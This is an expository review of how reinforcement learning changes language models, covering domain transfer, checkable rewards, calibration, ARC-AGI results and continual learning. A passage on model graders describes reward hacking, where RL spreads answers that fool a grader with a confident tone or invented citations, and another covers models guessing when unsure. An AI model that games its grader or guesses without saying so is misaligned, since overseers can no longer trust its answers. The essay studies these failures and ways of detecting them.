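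They also changed the story around the arithmetic, for instance from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. RL carried the skill into the new setting if simple problems from that setting had made up at least 1% of pretraining, but not if they had made up only 0.1%. If the 1% threshold applied to DeepSeek's much newer V4.1-Flash, which was pretrained on 45 trillion tokens, a subject would need 450 billion tokens. That is more than all the text used for GPT-3, and most professions have not written that much. But the threshold may depend on the amount of text rather than its share, which would make it far easier to meet.

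The largest comparison so far mostly supports the skeptics. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 publicly released models with their pre-RL versions, which could already write out long reasoning. Yang split each gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems the earlier model got wrong in all eight tries.

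When the token limit was tight, most of the change in scores came from models finishing their answers within it. On one group of problems, the RL-trained models scored 68% and the earlier models 44% with a limit of 4,000 tokens, but the earlier models scored 80% with a limit of 64,000. Newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 points on any test set. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained models had solved, and just five (3.5%) held up.

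These models had 32 billion parameters or fewer and were probably trained with far less RL than leading companies now use. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would change their result. So the findings are strong evidence about open models trained with simple recipes, but much weaker evidence about the best models of late 2026.

On long tasks, there is little difference between making a model "only more reliable" and making it more capable, because small mistakes add up over many steps. On a 200-step task where every step must succeed, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% per step raises the success rate from one in 1.4 billion attempts to about one in eight.

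### Training on one domain, testing on others

Even if RL mainly draws out skills learned in pretraining, rewarding one skill could draw out others. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) with a pretrained model of 4 billion parameters. Each run used only 5,000 prompts, which were either mathematics problems or ordinary chat requests. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer or from a reward model trained on people's preferences.

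| RL training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics raised the programming score by 24 points, although the training problems contained almost no programming. Training on chat raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics did. This is real transfer between domains, but a model can hardly learn to program from a few thousand competition problems. More likely, the model had learned programming in pretraining, and almost any sensible reward taught it to work through a question carefully. Conversation scores, however, stayed low unless the reward model did the grading, and they rose as more of the prompts were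 chat requests.

Yang's comparison also contains some evidence of transfer. Nearly all the recipes trained mainly on competition mathematics, with physics making up at most about 1% of the RL data. Sixteen of the 20 models started from versions that already finished within the limit, and all 16 became more reliable at physics, by about 3 points on average.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model predicted how a computer system would respond to an agent's actions. RL on typed terminal commands raised its score on such commands from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose by about 12 points for web search, 11.5 for software engineering and 5 for calls to outside tools. *Qwen-AgentWorld* attributes these gains to general knowledge of how environments behave. But the gains began within ten training steps, which is very little time to learn about search engines, so RL may again have brought out abilities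 the model already had.

The results depend on which domains a study pairs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy for models trained on one of four kinds of problem and tested on another. This minimum was higher than the untrained model's in nine of twelve pairings. Training on mathematics helped most widely. Training on SQL database queries lowered the minimum for mathematics by about 4 points, even though a program can check SQL just as easily.

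The most discouraging result comes from agents. Liu and colleagues took a model that already followed instructions and trained it by RL in one of four text environments: a shopping site, a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban, household chores and a science laboratory. When they started from their better-prepared version of the model, its success rate rose by 20 to 61 percentage points in the training environment but fell in each of the other three, whichever one it trained in. For instance, training on household chores cut success in the laboratory from 18% to 10%.

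Sutskever had guessed at something like this in his interview with Patel, when he suggested that RL might make models "a little too single-minded".

Liu and colleagues reduced the damage by adding irrelevant detail to the training environment, such as a kitchen monitor showing a shopping page. This is similar to training a game agent on more varied levels. It raised average success in the other environments by 6% to 43% relative to the same training without the added detail, but in eight of nine pairings the model still did worse than before RL.

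Yin and colleagues found gains where Liu and colleagues found losses, probably because they started with different models. A freshly pretrained model has a lot of unused ability that any reward can bring out, while a model that already follows instructions has less, so the losses from specializing become visible. If that is right, the easy transfer happens once, early in RL, and companies can't count on it happening again with each new environment.

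### Combining skills

Most real work needs several skills at once, and practicing them separately may not be enough. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill alone but mostly failed on problems that needed both. Their accuracy stayed near zero on problems that called for a new kind of solution.

Sun and colleagues got better results with programs that simulate a bouncing ball. After training separately on features such as rotating containers, moving containers and gravity, their model solved 60–70% of problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. They suggest that a programmer can combine two simulations by joining the code, while a mathematician may need an idea that links the two skills. The model still scored near zero on problems that needed a new kind of solution, such as finding a starting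 position from which the ball repeats its path forever.

In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen a few worked problems with two linked parts learned through RL to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, RL did not improve the model's performance, although it could do each part by itself. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills more than training on separate skills improves combined tasks. It recommends rewarding whole multi-step tasks rather than isolated drills. This is sensible, but whole tasks are slower and more expensive to grade.

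### Where a program can check the answer

If transfer is limited, models should improve fastest where developers can reward them directly. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* gives the usual explanation of why this is easier for mathematics and code, which have verifiable answers, than for pleasing text, where the reward depends on people's tastes. R1 fits this pattern, since *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) attributes the model's gains on general knowledge tests mainly to questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

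Checking also helps when the model is in use. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts. With 10,000 attempts it will almost certainly produce one, and the checker will pick it out. If the model instead writes one brilliant business plan in 1,000 attempts, the user has to read through 10,000 plans to find the good ones. Yue and colleagues used pass@k only to measure what a model can do at all, but it also comes close to measuring practical usefulness in mathematics, though it is nearly irrelevant for business plans.

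Mathematics is the strongest case. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Anthropic's model Claude, guiding the approach until Claude, in his words, "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines in the language Lean, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks.

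*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. AI had helped resolve 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which a computer can look for by brute force, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

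These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that RL only changes how often a model gives answers it could already give after pretraining. Sampling 1,024 answers from a model that has only been pretrained would not produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. However, the results don't isolate the effect of RL, because better pretraining, longer reasoning, teams of agents and human guidance all contributed.

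Checkable rewards may not fully explain why AI has progressed faster in mathematics than in other fields. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, its literature goes back centuries, and AI companies have chosen it as a showcase. But AlphaZero also learned from exact results, and it became superhuman at games, a field with little commercial value. The speed of AI progress in mathematics and games is therefore good evidence that checkable rewards help a great deal, but not that progress elsewhere must be slow.

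### Knowing when not to guess

Knowing when to say "I don't know" is useful in nearly every job, and leading models differ widely at it. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures how often each one guesses when it can't give the right answer. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 59% of the time in November 2026. In late October the figure was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The firm ran the models at different effort settings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

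A simple right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 on average and an honest "I don't know" is worth nothing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs c points. Guessing then pays only if the chance of being right is above

c / (1 + c)

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer when it is at least 50% sure, and with a penalty of 3, when it is at least 75% sure. This scoring works for any question with a known answer. Developers can therefore reward a model for answering only when it is sure enough, though this is harder than rewarding a correct proof. The low figures for the Gemini models suggest that guessing is partly a choice developers make in training.

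Expressing the right degree of doubt remains hard for anything other than a plain fact. A lawyer's memo might be right about the statute, questionable on one precedent and wrong about the judge. The model should express a different degree of doubt about each, and no answer key exists for that. Carryover from quiz questions would be most useful in such cases, but the Artificial Analysis figures don't cover them.

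### Can a model be the grader?

Developers try to extend RL to such work by having a model do the grading. Brown's *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* surveys the options, including using language models as judges and scoring answers with rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. Another option is to base the reward on changes that programmers actually made to their code.

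Graders clearly help at first. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training with the reward model produced by far the best conversation scores without hurting mathematics performance. However, another language model judged those conversations, and it may favor some of the same qualities as the reward model. When the scoring discounted length and formatting, the model trained on chat still led the one trained on checked mathematics, 77.0 to 62.8, so those features can't fully explain its lead.

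RL makes rare successes common, but it also makes rare tricks common. If one answer in 1,000 fools the grader with a confident tone or an invented citation, training will reinforce it just as it reinforces good work.

In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured how this plays out, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judgment, trained smaller graders to imitate it, and then used RL to push a language model toward high scores from the small graders. Those scores kept rising. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, roughly following

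true gain = d × (α − β log d)

where d measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point, and α and β come from the fit. With α = 2 and β = 1, the gain peaks when d is about 2.7 and is back to zero at about 7.4. Larger graders made β smaller, which postponed the peak.

Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers reduced this kind of gaming. They could check the steps because they had built every problem and knew each step of its solution. Outside such puzzles, somebody has to keep comparing the grader's scores with new judgments from people who had no part in training it, and stop or retrain the grader when they start to diverge. Expert judgment is slow and expensive, so skills that depend on it will probably improve more slowly than skills a program can check.

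## Whether these systems learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people

A system can excel at the tasks its developers rewarded and still learn new ones slowly. The best-known measure of how quickly systems learn new tasks is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. Chollet equates intelligence with learning skills efficiently, so the tests require almost no knowledge and every task has its own rules. AI systems took about five years to pass 75% on the first version, at most 15 months on the second, and less than six months on the third.

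### Puzzles with a hidden rule

Each puzzle in the first two versions of the ARC benchmark shows a few pairs of colored grids, typically three, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts at drawing the second. For example, if blocks float in the middle of each first grid and lie at the bottom of each second one, the rule is that blocks fall, and the solver has to apply it to a new arrangement. Another puzzle might be about symmetry. Solvers need only what small children know. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the first version's private puzzles.

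The program that won a 2020 competition on the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark scored about 20% by trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Over the next few years, developers increased the computation behind language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best score was still only around 34% in early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Among plain language models, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation.

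This is some of the best evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that more computation and data are enough. Four years of scaling added five points, while training models to reason before answering added about 70 within months. The result fits the middle version of the claim well, because o3 was still a pretrained network that learned from reward. However, OpenAI had trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles, which ARC Prize publishes so that test-takers can learn the format.

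The second version, from March 2025, kept the format but required longer chains of reasoning. People needed several minutes per puzzle instead of about 30 seconds. ARC Prize (2025) reported that at launch, plain language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored in single digits. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5%. In the yearly open competition, where teams must publish their solutions and run them offline, the winning score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

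ARC Prize lists people at 100% on ARC-AGI-2, which is misleading. The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* points out that this figure means at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved it. The average tester solved about 53% of the puzzles that ARC Prize uses to score companies' models. GPT-5.2 matched that for $1.90 per puzzle, less than the $5 that testers earned for each one they solved. The testers had 90 minutes and could skip puzzles that looked hard, so 53% probably understates what people can do when they have a reason to persist.

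### Did companies train on puzzles like these?

Chollet and colleagues think that companies trained their models on ARC data, though they can't say whether this was deliberate or how much it helped. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are ARC's own codes for colors, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention colors or ARC. The model must have learned the codes in training, possibly from web pages, since the practice puzzles have been public since 2019.

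A developer could deliberately prepare a model much more thoroughly by asking it to invent and solve new puzzles, checking the answers with a program, training the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeating this millions of times. Eventually almost any private puzzle would resemble one the model had practiced, even if the private puzzles stayed secret.

Even a very small network can score well on the first version of ARC after narrow training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, less than a two-thousandth of GPT-3's, that trained only on ARC data for about four hours on one chip. It solved about 76% of the first version's public evaluation puzzles, roughly matching o3's well-known score on a different set, but only about 17% on the second version. This network cannot read a sentence, so a high score on the first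 version is weak evidence of general ability.

Another small network, CompressARC, is more encouraging for deep learning. It has 76,000 parameters and no training before it sees a puzzle. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and uses gradient descent to look for the shortest description of the grids. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the first version's evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. So gradient descent can sometimes find a rule from three examples without earlier training.

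### Games without instructions

The third version, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 short video games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on it, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move, and nothing changes until the player acts. No one tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things, and then plan how to win. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced.

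The designers avoided letters, numbers and anything that looks like an existing game. They published 25 games as a demonstration, reserved 55 for testing companies' models and kept another 55 for the open competition. They made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practice on the public games would help less.

ARC Prize scores each level by comparing the number of actions that people and the AI system needed:

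level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the system needs 20, the system scores 25% on that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between moves doesn't lower the score. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the weights run from 1 to 5. A system that finished the first three levels with twice the human number of actions, then got stuck, would score (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%.

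At first no level could score more than 100%. In April ARC Prize raised that cap to 115%, so finishing one level quickly can make up for being slightly slow on another, though a whole game still can't score more than 100%. ARC Prize also stops a run once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A system that finishes a level therefore earns at least 4% of that level's value, and a system with an overall score below 1% finished hardly any levels.

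ARC Prize set the human standard by testing paid members of the public in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it. The standard for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard was originally the second-best player's number of actions, which depended too much on luck.

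Players who gave up do not affect the human standard, and many did. ARC Prize's records for the 25 public games show 342 attempts, of which 145, or 42%, reached the end. All ten players finished the game called r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35. Using the same records, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48%. *momom2's Shortform* calls the contrast between "100% human-solvable" and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking". That is too harsh, because ARC Prize publishes its rule, but the contrast did make the gap in March look about twice as wide as it was for an average player, though even that gap was enormous.

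### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

| Model | Listed | Standard harness | Provider's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (the best at launch) | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | before July | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 24 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
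| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17 | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores are for the 55 private games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. Most come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and Faisal reports the standard-harness scores for the two November models. The last two columns differ mainly in how much the model can remember from one move to the next.

The early models failed in ways that look like poor learning. ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often detected that a key rotated an object without working out why a player would rotate it. They also misidentified the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules from those games. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly assuming that a click teleported its character. The mistake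 didn't matter on that level, but it did on the second, and the model never recovered.

By September, however, Astra used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human standard when run with OpenAI's settings. That standard excludes everyone who gave up, so it is already higher than ordinary human performance. Some have objected that ARC Prize set the bar too high for AI, but a higher bar makes Astra's result more impressive.

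Most smaller and open models still score about what the leading models scored in spring or early summer. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% in October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the first two versions of the benchmark but 2.6% on the third. Some of these models may have run only in the standard harness, which would lower their scores. But GPT-5.6 also did very well on the puzzles and poorly on the games, so a model that can solve puzzles when shown all the evidence at once evidently can't always find the evidence itself.

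### One model, two scores

ARC Prize wanted every model to play through the same simple harness, without tools. It argued that scores would otherwise partly measure the intelligence of the engineers who wrote the software, not just the model's general intelligence. In The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet argues that ordinary people can play these games without special help, so a generally intelligent system shouldn't need it either.

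Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to write harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python programs to search the record of what it had seen. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of a game called tr87, against 0% without it. On another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses work on games their builders have seen and fail on unfamiliar ones.

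The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because tr87 may not have been a known game. *ARC-AGI-3* lists three games that the harness's builders targeted, and neither tr87 nor bp35 is among them. If tr87 was new to them, the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another, bp35, which is the public game that people finished least often. The result does show that Opus 4.6 could perceive the games and control them well enough to win at least one, so its score of zero without the harness was not just a problem with reading the screen.

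OpenAI complained that the standard harness damaged a model's memory. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and left it with a list of past moves and short notes, so the model had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record holds only about 40 screens, while people take around 50 actions to complete one level of the public game vc33.

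GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The model also wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but any customer can use the same settings.

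Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he allows settings that a company offers to everyone, but not software written for this test. He thought that using different settings for different companies created "a potential parity issue", but an acceptable one if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

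The score with the provider's settings seems more relevant to whether AI learns as efficiently as people. People remember why they made their last move, and they would also play badly if they forgot it every few seconds. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies, though it puts models trained to rely on preserved reasoning at a disadvantage. The standard harness is also more open, because ARC Prize can read the notes a model keeps there but can't read the reasoning that OpenAI's settings preserve.

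Memory made a large difference to Astra's performance. With its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with OpenAI's settings. Maximum reasoning effort raised its score in the standard harness to only 62.7%. Astra was also cheaper and faster with OpenAI's settings, using 49% fewer tokens in the games it solved under both setups.

But memory doesn't explain the whole improvement since July. With the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and Astra then scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. In the standard harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Much of the press compared 99.9% with 7.8%, which mixes the two conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out after the site had made the same mistake in its own coverage.

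Better software can also greatly improve the scores of weaker models. The Next Web reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. In the open competition, Tufa Labs led at the end of June with an open model of 27 billion parameters that played by writing and running Python. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that letting it improvise worked better. Tufa Labs won the final round with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score in the standard harness, though on a different set of private games. The competitors built their systems for this test, so the result shows what preparation can achieve but isn't evidence that small models are general.

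### What a perfect score establishes

The result shows that the best systems can enter a small unfamiliar world, work out its rules and goal by acting in it, and reach the goal in fewer moves than a typical untrained person. Many critics of deep learning expected this to take much longer. In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues still described machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation to produce paradigm-shifting innovation" as science fiction. About eight months later, systems had achieved this adaptation in games of this kind, but whether they can produce the innovation is still an open question.

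This efficiency looks better when measured in moves than in dollars. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The score also leaves out the experience each player brings, such as decades of life for a person or trillions of words of text for a model.

ARC Prize says that the result is not AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The games are deterministic, meaning that the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and each has a fixed goal chosen by its designer. They don't include colleagues who change their minds, conflicting goals or mistakes that surface weeks later, all of which a new employee faces.

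It is unknown whether companies prepared for the third version, as they may have for the first two. The format had been public since a preview in the summer of 2025, and a developer could generate thousands of similar games for a model to practice on. ARC Prize tries to exclude specially prepared systems, but it can't inspect a company's training data. A prepared model's result would still be informative, because the private games use mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones. The model would have to apply its skill to new rules, as the agents in DeepMind's XLand project did. Success would show that it can learn new grid games quickly, which is a narrower ability than learning new tasks in general.

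Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by giving Astra interactive tasks that look nothing like ARC's grids and comparing how many moves it and untrained people need. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol had already beaten commercial games such as *Pokémon FireRed*, but the web has many guides to that game. Its success at a randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended, is better evidence, though nobody compared its efficiency there with a beginner's.

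ARC Prize is working on a fourth version of its benchmark for the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will target what the organizers call the invention gap, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the application of known ones. This will be harder to design than the earlier versions. Previously, ARC Prize could pay people to try a game for a few minutes and keep it if two in ten finished, but most people rarely have a new idea on demand. A test of invention may therefore need a different human standard, and a system that failed it might still match most people.

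## Whether they can keep learning after training ends

Developers freeze a language model's weights before releasing it, so they don't change with use. A system that works out an unfamiliar game in a few dozen moves therefore has to work it out again the next time, unless something outside the network has kept a record. A new employee, by contrast, keeps improving for months by learning things like which customers complain and which spreadsheet contains the error. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Dwarkesh Patel in June 2025 called the lack of this ability in language models a "huge huge problem" and predicted that nobody would solve it in the next few years.

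Companies could keep training a model after release, but two problems discourage this. New training tends to erase old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains for long enough can also become slow to learn anything new, which they call loss of plasticity.

### Why new training overwrites old abilities

Researchers showed in 1989 that training a network on one task after another could erase what it learned first. This happens because the network uses the same weights for many tasks. For example, a unit with two inputs, no bias and weights (1, 0) has learned to output 1 for the input (1, 1). It is then trained to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Because the second input is zero, gradient descent changes only the first weight, moving it from 1 to 0. The unit now gets the new example right, but it also outputs 0 for (1, 1). Weights of (0, 1) would have given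 the correct output for both, but training on the new example alone could not change the second weight.

Training a network alternately on an old fact and a new one would find weights that store both. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, calls access to old data during new training the most reliable protection against forgetting. But this requires storing the old data and paying to process it again. Bosch wants to predict when its machines will need maintenance, but their sensors produce too much data to keep. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) tested methods designed to limit forgetting on five years of Bosch data covering 25 product configurations. The methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included a separate model for each configuration. Continual learning is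 therefore already useful for at least one narrow task.

Another remedy is to change fewer weights. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses a language model with a large table of memory slots, and any piece of text activates only a few of them. To teach the model new facts, the researchers updated only the slots that those facts activated much more than ordinary text did. Ordinary training on the new facts lowered the model's score on NaturalQuestions, a standard set of general-knowledge questions, by 89%. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small add-on to a frozen network, lowered it by 71%, and the sparse updates lowered it by 11% while teaching the model just as much.

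Even an 11% loss would be a lot for a system that had to learn something every week. If each new batch of facts caused the same proportional loss, ten batches would leave the model with 31% of its original score. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) later added memory layers to pretrained models and again found little forgetting. With ordinary training, the model learned little of the new material and became much worse at school mathematics problems.

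### Why a network can stop learning

The best-known experiments on loss of plasticity are in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper that Rich Sutton co-wrote. The researchers paired ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, which gives about half a million possible tasks, such as telling cats from houses. One network learned the tasks in sequence, training on 1,200 photographs for each and then taking a test on 200 new ones. The tasks stayed equally hard on average, so a falling score would mean that the network was getting worse at learning.

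The networks classified up to 88% of the test photographs correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task they scored close to a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some scored below it. The researchers tried many architectures and step sizes, which changed when the decline began but rarely prevented it.

A similar pattern appeared in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it was failing every attempt, even though neither the robot nor the floor had changed.

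Part of the explanation is that some units die. The function *f* turns negative sums into zero, so a unit whose sum is negative for every input always outputs zero. Its slopes are then zero too, so gradient descent never adjusts it again. The surviving units become more alike, and their weights tend to grow. The same step changes a larger weight proportionally less. For example, a step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

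A new network starts with small, varied, random weights, and long training uses up that variety. Dohare and colleagues' method, continual backpropagation, keeps putting some of it back. Alongside ordinary gradient descent, it keeps a running score for every unit:

utility ← 0.99 × utility + 0.01 × |output| × (total size of the unit's outgoing weights)

A unit that is usually silent, or that the next layer mostly ignores, gets a low score. Every so often the method picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the replacement doesn't disturb what the network already does. The new unit would have the lowest score, so the method protects it from replacement for the first 100 or 1,000 updates to give it time to become useful.

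Continual backpropagation needs to replace very few units. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize 5 kinds of image, then 10, and so on up to 100. Its last layer had 512 units and the replacement rate was one in 100,000 per update, so about one unit was replaced every 200 updates. Ordinary training ended up 5% less accurate than starting again from scratch with all the classes, and continual backpropagation eliminated that gap.

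On the paper's ImageNet tasks, a simple penalty on large weights kept the network improving for at least 5,000 tasks without random replacement. This somewhat weakens the paper's conclusion that gradient descent needs a random component to keep learning. Both the penalty and random replacement are small changes to ordinary training, so either is a refinement of the kind that the middle version of the claim allows.

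Sutton now goes further, saying in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The *Nature* experiments don't show this. In the 100-class test, the network kept training on the old classes so that forgetting would not interfere, and the ImageNet test did not measure whether the network could still do earlier tasks. Replacing idle units leaves the useful ones alone, but gradient descent can still overwrite the useful ones.

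### Do large language models lose plasticity?

These networks were tiny by current standards, and larger ones might not have the problem. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested this with language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters. The researchers trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then on as much Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and repeated the sequence for up to 48 rounds. After each round they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

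At first, learning other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese faster. Every model eventually slowed down, the small ones first, but the decline was much milder than the collapse on ImageNet. A model with 27 million parameters took 320 billion tokens to fall back to its first-round speed. Models that read all eight languages mixed together also slowed down, so sudden changes of language are not the only cause.

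The onset of the decline followed a power law,

T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model can read before it starts to slow down. Doubling the size of a model delays the onset by a factor of about 1.8. For a billion parameters the law gives 1.8 trillion tokens, which fits a 2025 study by Jacob Springer and colleagues, who found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than about 2 trillion.

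Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that scale alone cannot prevent plasticity loss. That may be true in the limit, but their formula suggests it is not a near-term problem for large models. For a network the size of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, with 552 billion parameters, the formula predicts that plasticity loss would begin after roughly 330 trillion tokens, about seven times as many as DeepSeek used for pretraining. That network is more than 1,700 times the size of the largest model they tested, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

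The cause of plasticity loss is also less clear in language models. In the 53-million-parameter model, over 95% of the units in one layer went nearly silent. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost the most plasticity, silent units did not increase after the fifth round, even though learning kept getting worse. Nobody has yet shown that replacing silent units would help a frontier model.

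Two smaller tests support the same conclusion. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), a pretrained model with half a billion parameters learned three tasks in a row, and the later ones were only mildly harder to learn. *FIRE* (2026) found that a small language model lost more plasticity the longer it had pretrained. Resetting all its weights did not help, although a full reset had worked for image networks, which have far less to lose from one. For now, forgetting looks like a more urgent problem than plasticity loss for anyone who wants to keep training a large model after release.

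### Is the world too big for a fixed model?

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Sutton argued that agents need to keep learning because the world is always far more complex than any agent in it, a claim they call the big world hypothesis. An agent can therefore store only an approximation of the world, and that approximation becomes outdated.

If a forecaster could remember only one number and had to predict tomorrow's temperature, the best fixed choice would be the yearly average, which in many cities is off by ten degrees in January and July. Replacing the number every evening with that day's temperature would usually reduce the error to a few degrees. A forecaster with more memory could store an average for every date, but would still do better by also checking the current weather.

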